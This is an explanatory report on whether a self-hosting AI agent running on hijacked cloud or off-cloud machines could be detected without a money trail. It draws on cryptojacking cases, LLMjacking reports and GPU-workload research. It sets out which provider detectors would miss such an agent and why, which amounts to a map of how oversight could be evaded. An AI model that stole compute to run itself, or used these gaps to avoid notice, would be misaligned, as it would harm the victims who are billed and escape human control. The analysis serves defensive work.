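# Detecting hijacked cloud compute by its use when there is no money to follow

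## What does stolen compute leave behind when no money changes hands?

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers over the internet, and customers pay for what they use. For years, thieves have broken into customers' accounts to use those computers at the customers' expense, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by performing calculations that a currency's network rewards. This kind of theft is called cryptojacking. The thief eventually has to exchange the coins for ordinary money, which investigators can trace.

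An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. An agent could steal the same machines and have nothing to sell, because it could use the computing power to run itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and do inference, which means running the model to produce output, on their own hardware. A self-hosting agent runs its own weights on machines it controls, without calling a company's model service. The thieves in the cases below are all people, so the agent case is a projection from what they did.

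When there is no payment to trace, defenders can still monitor or limit use. Providers look for activity that departs from an account's usual pattern (anomaly detection), cap how much of a resource an account may have (quotas) and send alerts when spending climbs. Network teams monitor traffic, and the owner of a stolen key can disable it (credential revocation). How well these measures would work against a self-hosting agent depends first on what traces the theft leaves and who can see them.

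### Accounts, credentials and machines

A cloud account holds everything a customer rents, and the provider bills the customer through it. Microsoft calls roughly the same thing a "tenant". People and programs get in with credentials, which can be passwords, access keys, or the temporary tokens that a login produces. Anyone who presents a valid credential gets its permissions. A hijacked account is a real customer's account controlled by an intruder with stolen credentials, who may look just like the customer at login.

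Customers create and change machines, users and permissions by sending requests to an interface called the control plane, and the provider logs these requests. A new machine is usually a virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate computer. The control plane does not monitor the programs and files inside a running machine, so its log records that a machine was launched but not that someone ran a model on it.

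The machines that matter most for AI contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits them to both AI models and cryptocurrency mining. The NVIDIA T4, a modest GPU, has 2,560 cores. Microsoft lists the T4, V100 and A100 as the GPUs that thieves abused most in an analysis of cloud mining with performance figures from February 2023. All three are also commonly used for AI, so thieves who want to mine cryptocurrency target much the same hardware as those who want to run AI models.

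### From a login to a bank account

Joshua Armbrust resigned from Digital River, a Minnesota e-commerce company, in February 2020. Between that December and the following May, he accessed its AWS account without permission and used AWS machines to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, in *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). He sent the coins to a digital wallet, which holds the keys to cryptocurrency, and then to Coinbase, an exchange where people sell coins for dollars. The two Coinbase accounts were in his name alone, according to the same office's earlier announcement, *Northern Minnesota Man Indicted for “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2024). He sold the coins for a little over $7,000 and moved the money to his Wells Fargo account. The mining cost Digital River more than $45,000.

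Prosecutors do not say how he got in or which mining pool he used, if any, but Microsoft describes how such thefts usually go. In nearly all the cases its investigators saw, the accounts lacked multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and they suspect that the thieves mostly had leaked credentials. Once in, the thief creates many virtual machines, installs mining software and joins the machines to a mining pool, a service that combines miners' work and shares out the coins. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, in which intruders with stolen credentials had miners running within ten minutes of getting in.

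The mining pool is the first financial step in this chain. To get paid, a miner gives the pool a wallet address, and with a currency such as Ethereum, anyone can read the public ledger and see where the coins go next. The address is first linked to a name at the exchange, where customers generally have to identify themselves, and then again at the bank.

Charles Parks took more trouble than Armbrust did over moving the proceeds. In 2021 he obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two providers and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He moved the proceeds through exchanges, a marketplace for digital collectibles, an online payment provider and banks. Prosecutors alleged in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million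 Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) that he did this to "disguise the audit trail", but they were still able to list where the money had gone.

Money helps tie a theft to a person, but there is little sign in these cases that it shortened the dwell time, meaning how long an intruder keeps a stolen resource before losing it. Armbrust's mining ended in May 2021, and he first appeared in court in November 2024. Parks's scheme ran until August 2021, and he was arrested in April 2024. Sometimes the first clue comes from the customer accounts. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine* reports that a cloud provider went to Europol, the European Union's police agency, in January 2023 with information about compromised customer accounts, and that the Ukrainian authorities opened an investigation based on it. The operation had begun in 2021, so that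 clue was slow to emerge too.

### What an agent can leave out

A self-hosting agent still needs a way in and machines to run on. If it launches new machines, it still uses a stolen credential and makes control-plane requests. It needs a model's weights and the software to run them instead of a mining program, and it has no need for the mining pool, wallet, exchange or bank.

Without the last three, investigators lose a slow route to a person. Without the pool, defenders lose something much quicker. Microsoft calls a connection from a customer's machine to any mining pool a strong indication of compromise, and it publishes a list of pool addresses to look for. Such an address is a signature, a known mark of a known threat. Miners connect to pools in order to get paid, so the most recognisable thing about their network traffic is a by-product of wanting money. (Mining detectors use other evidence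 too, and some of it may carry over to inference.)

Stealing compute for inference also has different economics from stealing it to mine cryptocurrency. Mining in the cloud is, in Microsoft's words, "not financially viable if one is paying for the compute", and works only when someone else pays. In both prosecutions, the thief made far less than the compute cost: Armbrust got about 16 cents for every dollar he cost Digital River, and Parks got less than 29 cents for every dollar of computing he took. Microsoft also observes that a mining thief has to launch machines very quickly to make a profit, and that this almost always produces an unusual pattern. An agent doing its own inference has no coins to sell, and the price of Ethereum doesn't affect how many machines it needs. It might still launch machines quickly, but not to make mining profitable.

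All of this assumes the hard case, in which the agent neither buys nor sells anything. If it bought its stolen credentials from a broker or rented out spare capacity, there would be a payment to trace and someone at the other end of it.

### The thief's money and the victim's bill

"Financial trail" can mean the thief's own income and payments or the victim's bill. A self-hosting agent need not have any income or payments, but the victim's bill can remain, because the provider meters each machine and charges the account for it, whoever launched it. Armbrust made $7,000 from the same machines that cost Digital River $45,000. Had he used them to run a language model for his own purposes, he would not have made the $7,000, but Digital River would still have been billed $45,000.

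For detection, the bill works as a usage meter in dollars. It shows how much the account used and of what, but not the purpose, because an hour on a given GPU costs the same whether the GPU is mining or doing inference. The Parks case shows how a provider can see the usage without knowing its purpose. Parks had opened the accounts himself under a variety of names, so the unpaid balances fell on the providers. When they asked about his usage, he told one of them that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed.

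Someone also has to check the meter, preferably before the end of the month. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* (2026), a Polish report on stolen AI access, describes the invoice as a late alarm. Some thefts add very little to metered usage, or happen on systems that aren't metered.

### Three forms of theft

Stolen computing power takes three forms, which differ in who owns the machine and whether it was already running.

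*Launched machines* are new machines that an intruder creates in a hijacked account. The AWS campaign of November 2025 used them. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* describes another case, published by Google's threat analysts in September 2026, in which an intruder started GPU machines in a victim's cloud account and ran an AI system there at the victim's expense. Launching a machine goes through the control plane, so it leaves log entries, and each machine adds to the bill.

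An *added process* is a program that an intruder starts on a cloud machine the customer is already running. No new machine appears, so there may be no launch request to find. The bill may hardly change, since customers commonly pay for a rented machine by the hour whether it is busy or idle. Inside the machine, however, an extra program is running and there is less capacity for everything else. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking*, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that thieves may take so much capacity that a machine stops responding, which someone would notice.

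*Off-cloud machines* are computers outside any cloud account, such as a company's own server or a laboratory workstation. They have no control plane and no metered invoice, though somebody pays for the electricity. There are plenty of them, and some already have AI software installed. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig, cited hereafter by surname, reports in *LLMjacking evolved* (2026) that researchers have counted roughly 175,000 servers open to the internet that run Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. Such a server, he writes, "imposes no quota and no invoice". Google has found scripts that search for exposed Ollama servers in order to install the thieves' own models on them, according to Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking*. That is already self-hosting on other people's hardware, only without an agent in charge. (Some of those servers presumably sit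 in cloud accounts, where an intruder's model would count as an added process.)

### Stolen machines and stolen model access

Sysdig coined "LLMjacking", the title of Clark's article, in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to reach a victim's paid AI model services (LLM stands for large language model). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) also includes provisioning GPU hardware, as Help Net Security reports in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026). In this wider sense, LLMjacking means using someone else's paid access to AI models, or their machines, to run AI at their expense. A self-hosting agent on stolen machines would be an instance of it.

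An agent running its own weights on stolen compute would be an unusual case. Most incidents in the press coverage involve a hosted model, which a company runs on its own machines and sells by the request, and in many of them someone profits from the access. Help Net Security describes services that collect stolen access and resell it to subscribers, one for about $60 a month. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on. Defenders who prepare for that will probably focus on stolen keys and resellers, and only some of what they build will apply to an agent with its own weights.

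The provider of a hosted model receives every request and could examine it, but it may not notice anything wrong. According to Infor.pl, the provider treats stolen calls as ordinary use and charges the customer for them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) has a separate part for hijacked cloud services, including LLM queries, and warns that preventive controls cannot easily stop this kind of abuse because it relies on the system's normal features.

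Clark reports that on 12 June 2026 someone connected an automated hacking tool to an exposed Ollama server that Sysdig could monitor. Because the tool sent its full instructions to the model with every request, the researchers could read its whole design, from identifying a target's software to extracting passwords, and watch the developer add stages during the day. A month earlier, they had documented an intrusion by an agent whose model ran elsewhere, and they could see what the agent did but not its reasoning. When an agent hosts its own model on a stolen machine, no model company handles the requests, so only people with access to that machine could read them.

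### Who can see what

Four parties might notice signs of stolen compute: the cloud provider, the account holder, the machine's administrator and the operator of the network it is on. In a small company, the last three may be the same person.

| | Cloud provider | Account holder | Machine's operator | Network's operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched machines | Launch requests, metered use, similar events in other accounts | Launch requests in its own log, the bill | The intruder is the operator | Outgoing traffic |
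| Added process | Little change in metered use | Little change in the bill | An extra program, higher load | Outgoing traffic |
| Off-cloud machines | Nothing | There is no cloud account | An extra program, higher load | Outgoing traffic |
| Stolen access to a hosted model | Every request, if it also runs the model | The bill and usage records | There is no stolen machine | Often nothing, as the calls need not cross the victim's network |

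A cloud provider can compare activity across many customers' accounts, which no single customer can do. AWS found the November 2025 campaign because its engineers saw similar techniques in many accounts. AWS can see less of what happens inside any one machine, and its service for monitoring running programs works only if the customer turns it on. According to Microsoft, a provider may be able to detect the abuse of free trials, but theft inside a hijacked account is harder to identify because the thief is using a legitimate customer's login.

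Microsoft lists several oddities from its cases, including a user who had never launched a machine before, GPUs in an account that had never had any, and machines in regions that the customer did not normally use. A provider can find all of these in its logs, but only the customer knows what the account is for and can say whether there is an innocent explanation, such as a new project in the research department.

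When a thief launches new machines, nobody on the victim's side administers them, so the thief is best placed to see a model running. If the thief instead adds a process to an existing machine or uses a machine outside the cloud, its legitimate operator could list the running programs and find one that doesn't belong. The network's operator can see the destination, volume and timing of egress, the traffic leaving a machine or network, though encryption will usually hide the content.

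It may be that none of them looks. Clark points out that if an outsider has found an exposed model server, its owner, more or less by definition, isn't watching it. The owner would see higher load and an open port, and would have to be fairly curious to trace them to an intruder.

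## What would an agent's own inference look like from outside?

Running a language model takes up GPU memory and disk space, keeps the GPU busy on and off, draws power and moves data over the network. An owner could look for these traces of an intruder's model, most of which depend on the model's size. The examples below use one model that fits on a single GPU and another that needs a whole server.

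### Memory, disk and GPUs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about four bytes each in English. It needs its weights, also called parameters, to produce every token. They normally sit in the GPU's own memory, because fetching them from disk each time would be far too slow. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and people who run the models can round them to 8 or 4 bits to save space, usually with some loss of quality. Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits for each and dividing by eight gives the size in bytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits:

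70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 GB

A large data-centre GPU has 80 GB of memory, so this model fits on one with 45 GB to spare.

The model also needs a working cache. It stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has read or written, and it has to load all of them again for each new token, as *SweetSpot* (2026) explains. The cache therefore grows with the text. A common design for a model of this size has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes a number:

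80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = about 0.33 MB per token

An agent that kept 100,000 tokens of its own work in context would need about 33 GB of cache. The cache and the weights together would take 68 GB, which still fits on the one GPU.

Much bigger models are also free to download. The French company Mistral AI put the weights of Mistral Large 4 online on 29 October 2026, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives its size as roughly a trillion parameters. Taking the figure as 1.05 trillion, at 4 bits:

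1.05 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 GB

525 GB ÷ 80 GB per GPU = 6.6 GPUs

Seven GPUs would hold the weights but leave only 35 GB for everything else, while eight would leave 115 GB. A very long text could use a large part of that 115 GB, since Mistral lists a maximum context of a million tokens. Data-centre GPUs often come eight to a server, and according to news.at, every example in the model's documentation uses eight.

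Eight 80 GB GPUs is probably close to the minimum. The previous model has 675 billion parameters. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the makers of the popular model-serving program vLLM, suggests running it at 4 bits on four NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Together, those GPUs have about 768 GB of memory, and the weights take up about 340 GB.

The weights usually take up the same space on disk as in memory. The machine reads them once, when the model starts, and there may be little disk activity after that. A 35 GB file might go unnoticed on a busy server, but 525 GB is harder to overlook for someone who checks how full the disk is.

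### A large download and a trickle of text

Unless the weights are already on the machine, they have to get there over the network. Network speeds are in bits, so the 525 GB becomes 4,200 gigabits, and over a connection of 10 gigabits per second:

4,200 ÷ 10 = 420 seconds, or 7 minutes

At 1 gigabit per second it would take 70 minutes. The smaller model would need 28 seconds over the faster connection. These times assume that nothing else, such as the server at the other end, slows the transfer.

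Once the model is running, it produces very little data. At 50 tokens a second, a brisk speed for one stream of text, a full day's output comes to:

50 × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds = about 17 MB

That is about the size of a few phone photos. At this rate the agent would take more than 80 years to send out as many bytes as it downloaded in those seven minutes. Formatting and encryption increase the total, perhaps many times over if each token is sent separately, but it is still small compared with the download. If the software that acts on the model's output runs on the same machine, the text doesn't have to leave that machine.

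Besides generating text, an agent may open web pages, copy files or connect to other computers, and any of these could easily move more than 17 MB in a day. But that traffic depends on what the agent is doing, and would look much the same if its model ran somewhere else.

### Why generating text depends on memory bandwidth

Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. In the second, decode, it generates its answer one token at a time. For every token, the GPU has to read the weights from memory again, and it does only a little arithmetic with each weight. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) explains that moving the weights often takes longer than processing the token. When it does, the speed of decode is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can read its own memory.

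A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the GPU does about four operations for every byte it reads. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) gives the capacity of the RTX 3070, a laptop GPU, as roughly 79 operations per byte. Generating a single stream of text would therefore use only about 5% of that GPU's arithmetic capacity.

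For the 70-billion-parameter model, generating 50 tokens a second means reading 35 GB of weights 50 times a second, or 1,750 GB per second. An 80 GB A100 can read about 2,000 GB per second, so its memory bandwidth would be close to the limit while its arithmetic units were mostly idle.

Mistral Large 4 needs fifteen times as much memory but reads less of it for each token. It is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts, only a few of which are used for any one token. About 52 billion parameters are active at a time, according to News.at, which is 26 GB at 4 bits. Generating fifty tokens a second would therefore mean reading 1,300 GB per second across eight GPUs, or about 160 GB per second each. A very large model serving one agent could fill the memory of eight GPUs and still leave them all fairly lightly loaded.

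Batching, or serving several requests together, makes better use of the hardware because the GPU reads the weights once and uses them for the whole batch. On the laptop GPU's figures, computing with the weights would take as long as reading them at about twenty streams. But each stream has its own cache, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the part of the model that reads the cache remains limited by bandwidth at any batch size. An agent running many copies of itself would load a GPU quite differently from one working alone.

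### Power and the rhythm of the load

*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* found that small GPUs drew about the same average power in prefill and decode. A GPU spends most of decode waiting for its memory, but reading memory also takes a lot of energy. Measurements on a larger GPU, the L40S, suggest that memory-bound work draws less power. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, recorded 237 watts for a program limited by memory bandwidth and 349 watts for sustained arithmetic. Their memory-bound program was a simulated attack on memory chips, not a language model, so how much power decode draws on a data-centre GPU remains unclear from these two studies.

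*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a measured peak of 8.4 kW for a whole server with H100 GPUs during training. A similar server running an agent's model would probably stay below that, since in a study of cloud data centres cited in the same paper, inference left about 21% of the available power unused, compared with 3% for training. A few kilowatts around the clock would still be noticeable in a small laboratory, but not in a large data centre with thousands of other machines.

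The load also varies over time. An agent typically queries its model for the next step, runs a command and waits for the result before querying again. While it waits, the weights stay in memory but the GPU is mostly idle. Power is uneven even during inference, and *Minos* (2026) shows spikes throughout for a small Llama model on an AMD GPU. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes inference load as fluctuating randomly, whereas training resembles a steady industrial load when averaged over hours.

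This irregularity fades as more streams run in parallel. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, note that the combined fluctuations of M independent servers are only √M times those of one. The average load grows in proportion to M, so the relative fluctuations shrink by a factor of √M. Sixteen independent streams would vary a quarter as much, relative to their average, as one. An agent with plenty of parallel work and no reason to pause could look fairly steady.

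### How mining compares

A mining program repeats the same kind of calculation with different inputs for as long as it runs. It normally keeps the GPU at a constant load, because it has no user to wait for and every idle second costs the miner money. The calculation itself hardly changes, and *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes that changing it would require revising the currency's rules. An agent has no similar constraint on which model, precision or serving program it uses.

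| | Mining on a GPU | Inference for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | A few GB for Ethereum's former algorithm | 35 GB or 525 GB in the examples, plus cache |
| GPU load | Steady | Uneven with one stream, steadier with many |
| Disk | A small program | Usually tens or hundreds of GB |
| Inbound data | Small, regular messages | One large download, then little |
| Outbound data | Small, regular messages | About 17 MB of text a day for each stream |
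| Calculation | Fixed by the currency's rules | Depends on the model and software |

Memory bandwidth is a poor way to tell inference from mining, because the algorithm used until Ethereum mining ended in 2022 was also designed to depend on it. The amount of memory in use is more promising, since a miner has no obvious need for 35 GB, but many ordinary programs need that much, including any customer's own AI model.

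### Studies of telling workloads apart

Most of the recent research on identifying what a GPU is doing is meant to help enforce possible government limits on training powerful AI models, not to detect hijacked compute. Inspectors would need to know whether a data centre was training such a model, so the researchers look mainly for training, and inference is one of the things they need to rule out.

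The broadest test is in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded nine of the GPU's built-in measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds, during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. Of these runs, 264 were language-model inference and 36 were cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a random forest in which 400 decision trees vote, used 30 seconds of data at a time and distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

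The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar workloads and GPUs. An earlier version, whose examples included no disguised training runs, averaged 97.6% accuracy on workloads left out of those examples. When the classifier was trained on eight GPU models and tested on a ninth, its accuracy was still above 99%. When it was trained on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre hardware was often less than 50%.

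The problem with the 98.2% score for detecting stolen compute is that mining and inference both count as "not training", so mistaking one for the other would not lower it. The researchers also built a two-stage version that first separates AI from other work. They say that AI workloads can be distinguished from mining, but they give no separate figure for mining against inference. They also didn't test a model serving many users at once.

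Access to the measurements is another difficulty. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer can't interfere with the system that reads them. An intruder controls any machine it launches, so the readings there would have to come from the provider's side.

Measuring electricity outside the GPU avoids that dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models left out of its training data. But the inference traces covered only prefill, not text generation, and the other workloads did not include mining.

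A later test with the same type of GPU makes that result look less secure. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to recordings of a much smaller language model. The version trained partly on examples of disguised training labelled every prefill sample as training, although prefill was the only kind of inference in its training data. The version trained without those examples made the same mistake on only 2.4% of prefill samples. Good results on unfamiliar models in one collection evidently don't always carry over to recordings made by someone else.

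Of these researchers, only Benda and colleagues compare readings for mining, training and inference, and their evidence is weak. They ran simple stand-in programs on L40S GPUs, mostly for five minutes each. The "miner" drew a very steady 87 watts, and the "inference" program also stayed below 90. Data traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer separated the two better, at 41 KB per second for the miner and 627 KB for inference, but simulated data theft produced 603 KB, close to the inference figure. The miner used the same calculation as the training program, yet the GPU reported 0% utilisation and drew a quarter of the power. A program built to earn as much as possible would be expected to use the GPU more heavily. Benda and colleagues report no accuracy figure and no test on unfamiliar workloads.

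None of these experiments measured network traffic, so there is no accuracy figure to accompany the arithmetic for downloads and text. They also don't show that a building's electricity meter could reveal a single agent. Using simulated meter data, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of large training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Their method looks for a pulse that recurs about once a second as thousands of GPUs alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Generating text produces no such regular pulse, and a single stolen server would account for only a tiny part of the building's electricity use.

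There is therefore quite good evidence that training can be recognised, at least under test conditions, but much less that ordinary text generation can be distinguished from mining. The differences in memory and load do suggest that a purpose-built classifier could distinguish them well.

### Recognising inference does not reveal theft

Suppose someone built that classifier and it never made a mistake. A cloud provider with 10,000 machines running AI models, ten of them controlled by intruders, would get 10,000 correct alerts. More accuracy wouldn't eliminate the 9,990 alerts about customers using their machines as they intended.

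An agent's model can be the same open-weight download that a paying customer uses, running in the same software on the same type of GPU. The account's owner never agreed to the agent's use, but no measurement of power or memory can show that. Research on governing AI hardware has so far offered little help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that most of the proposed mechanisms are for training, and that no comprehensive framework exists yet for inference.

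To identify unauthorised use, a defender has to compare what a machine is doing with what its owner permits. Kimpson's method does this for a hypothetical inspector. The operator declares which work a GPU will do, the inspector records the GPU's electrical current during that work, and a program flags anything that looks different, without needing examples of forbidden work. In tests, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

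An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Harmless calculations missing from the declaration set it off almost continuously, and so did idling when Kimpson left it out of the recordings of normal work. When those recordings came from a single day, 29% of ordinary text generation on other days looked suspicious. When training made up 7% of the recordings, the program no longer detected one common kind of training at all. An intruder already present when a company records its normal activity could therefore be treated as normal.

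Kimpson's experiments used one small model on one GPU, and the hidden work was training. They don't show whether the method could detect an intruder's language model running beside the customer's own, which is harder because both models would be running inference.

Few cloud customers declare their work in this way, but many could say something useful about it. A company that has never run an AI model could state that there should be no inference on its machines, and then even a rough classifier would be valuable. A company that serves the same open-weight model as the intruder would need to know how many copies it runs, on which machines and at what times, because otherwise an extra copy could pass for one of its own.

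## Would the detectors built for mining notice it?

AWS, Google and Microsoft offer detectors for cryptojacking, and a self-hosting agent on stolen cloud machines might set some of them off. Some detectors look for a mining program or its network connections. Others look for a suspicious login or a sudden burst of new machines, and these signs would look the same if the machines went on to run a language model.

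### Three providers' detectors

AWS's main detector is Amazon GuardDuty. Customers have to turn it on separately in each region (a geographical group of data centres). According to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*, it then monitors three kinds of record without further setup. Control-plane logs show who made each request, when, and from which internet address. Flow logs list the traffic to and from the customer's machines. DNS logs list the names that machines look up to find an address, such as a website's or a mining pool's. They cover only machines that use AWS's own lookup service, which is the default. GuardDuty works from its own copy of these records, so changes to the account's log settings don't affect it.

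None of these records covers the programs running inside a machine. To monitor those, a customer can add Runtime Monitoring, which installs a small reporting program on each machine.

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection is part of the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual machines, and reads each virtual machine's memory from there. According to Google Cloud, it scans a machine immediately after its creation and every 30 minutes after that. An intruder controls everything inside a machine it has launched, but not the hypervisor, so the scans are harder to interfere with than a program on the machine itself. The scans start automatically for customers with the Premium tier of Google's Security Command Center.

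Microsoft's *Alerts for Resource Manager* explains that the alerts a Defender for Cloud customer gets depend partly on which plans it has enabled. The Defender for Resource Manager plan monitors control-plane requests. Defender for Servers adds alerts about activity on the machines, according to Microsoft's *Security alerts*.

| | What it monitors | How it gets turned on | Where alerts go |
|---|---|---|---|
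| GuardDuty | Control-plane requests, traffic records, DNS lookups | The customer enables it in each region | The customer's GuardDuty console |
| GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring | Programs inside machines | The customer enables it as an extra | The customer's GuardDuty console |
| Google VM Threat Detection | Memory and disks, from outside the machine | Automatic with Security Command Center Premium | The customer's Security Command Center |
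| Defender for Resource Manager | Control-plane requests | The customer enables the plan | The customer's Defender for Cloud |
| Defender for Servers | Activity on machines | The customer enables the plan | The customer's Defender for Cloud |

In every row, the alert goes to the customer, and someone there has to read it. A detector sends no alerts until the customer enables it, and AWS notes that GuardDuty ignores anything that happened earlier. AWS also recommends enabling it in regions the customer doesn't use, since an intruder may create machines there. This favours careful customers, and a company that has neglected multi-factor authentication may well have neglected its detectors too.

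### What the mining signatures match

GuardDuty and Google's scanner both look for signatures of mining. GuardDuty checks the IP addresses a machine contacts and the domain names it looks up against lists of those associated with cryptocurrency. With Runtime Monitoring, it can also recognise a mining program when one runs. Google's scanner computes hashes (short fingerprints of data) from parts of a machine's memory and compares them with the hashes of known miners. It also searches the memory for patterns such as the fixed numbers that mining calculations use.

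A machine that only runs a language model doesn't contact a mining pool or contain any mining code, so the signatures would have nothing to match.

AWS's *GuardDuty finding types* lists every alert the service can currently produce. Eight have Bitcoin, cryptocurrency or mining in their names, but none is specifically for an AI model running on an ordinary virtual machine.

AWS has recently added alerts for the theft of AI services, but they cover hosted models, which AWS runs for its customers. The alerts come from GuardDuty AI Protection, an optional feature that analyses requests to Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker. It became generally available on 14 July 2026, according to the Japanese cloud company Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた* (2026). AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* explains that the feature learns which models each user normally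 calls, from which addresses and with how many tokens, then flags departures from that pattern. The alerts have a default severity of "Low".

A self-hosting agent makes no such requests. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* mentions only one alert for models that customers run on their own rented machines, which warns that an intruder may have used credentials stolen from a machine to reach the model. That alert would help a company if someone else were using its model, but it wouldn't reveal a model that the intruder was running.

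A provider could write signatures for inference software without much technical difficulty. Popular serving programs such as vLLM and Ollama are free to download, so their fingerprints are as easy to collect as those of miners. Google doesn't list GPU memory among the things it scans, but these programs also use the machine's ordinary memory.

A signature for vLLM would match every customer who used vLLM, so a match would be little evidence of hijacking. A match for mining software is stronger evidence because AWS requires customers to get written approval before they mine cryptocurrency, as it explains in its advice on preventing mining. A miner on an AWS machine is therefore suspicious unless the customer has that approval. Some of these matches are still innocent, and AWS advises customers who work with cryptocurrency to suppress the alert.

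AWS suggests that customers find miners by keeping an automatic inventory of installed software. In a company that does no AI work, the same inventory could reveal an inference server, at least on machines the company administers.

An agent might also match a signature that has nothing to do with its model. Microsoft has alerts for toolkits, such as PowerZure, that intruders use to explore an Azure account and extract passwords or keys. GuardDuty can flag known malicious files and connections to known malicious addresses. If the agent used any of these, a defender might catch the break-in without learning that the intruder was a language model.

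### Alerts that don't depend on what the machines run

GuardDuty's anomaly detection uses a machine-learning model that evaluates all control-plane requests in an account, according to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*. It flags requests that are unusual for the user, based on who made them, from where, and what kind of request they were. An unusual attempt to list the account's resources has a default severity of "Low", while an unusual attempt to create an access key is "Medium". The model does not examine the program that a machine will run later.

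Microsoft's "Suspicious creation of compute resources detected" alert is triggered when someone creates computing resources on a larger scale than Microsoft has previously observed in that subscription, the unit in which Azure groups a customer's resources. Microsoft gives mining as the likely motive, but launching just as many machines for inference would also trigger the alert. Other alerts cover requests from suspicious addresses and sudden use of long-inactive accounts.

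Microsoft listed two more detectors in its 2023 analysis of cloud mining, one for creating GPU machines in bulk and the other for suspicious installation of a GPU extension, an add-on that installs the driver software a GPU needs. A language model needs GPU drivers just as a miner does, so someone has to install them if the machine doesn't already have them. Microsoft also found that intruders using stolen credentials had triggered high risk scores at login, before they created anything.

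One GuardDuty alert works more like a signature, but it also fires regardless of the workload. AWS tracks access keys that its threat researchers believe are compromised, and GuardDuty raises a high-severity alert when anyone uses one in the customer's account.

These alerts offer the best chance of catching an agent that launches its own machines, and they can arrive before the model has produced any tokens. They help much less with an added process, because an agent that gets into a running machine some other way and starts a program there may not need to make a control-plane request. Runtime Monitoring includes a medium-severity alert for running a new program file, which might catch a newly installed inference server, but only if the customer has paid to monitor that machine. None of these alerts covers off-cloud machines, and Google's scanner can't run on a company's own premises.

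### The AWS campaign of November 2025

The mining campaign that AWS discovered in November 2025 set off both kinds of alert. AWS published a fairly full account of it, which The Hacker News (2025) reported that December.

The intruders used stolen credentials with near-administrator permissions, from a network and location unusual for the accounts. They looked up each account's quota for launching machines. They also sent trial launch requests, which check whether a user has permission to create a machine but don't create one. AWS suggests that customers who don't normally make trial requests treat them as an early warning.

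The intruders, who had miners running within ten minutes, used two AWS services. On one, which runs packaged programs called containers, they created dozens of clusters, sometimes more than 50 in a single attack. The miner's container came from Docker Hub, a public library of containers. Someone had created it there on 29 October, four days before AWS says the campaign began, and it had more than 100,000 downloads before it disappeared.

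On the other service, which rents out virtual machines, they created 14 groups that could grow automatically. Each group had a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999:

14 × 20 = 280 machines

14 × 999 = 13,986 machines

The second figure is the maximum the settings allowed. In at least some cases, account limits stopped the intruders well before they reached it. Some of the groups were for GPU and other machine-learning hardware, and the rest were for ordinary machines. When the groups had used up their allowance, the intruders launched more machines individually.

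The intruders then turned on termination protection for every virtual machine they had launched. This setting prevents accidental deletion, and the owner has to turn it off before deleting a machine. A person can do that in a moment, but a clean-up program that doesn't include the step may fail. The intruders also created a function that anyone on the internet could call, and a user with permission to send email. AWS thinks they wanted the user for phishing.

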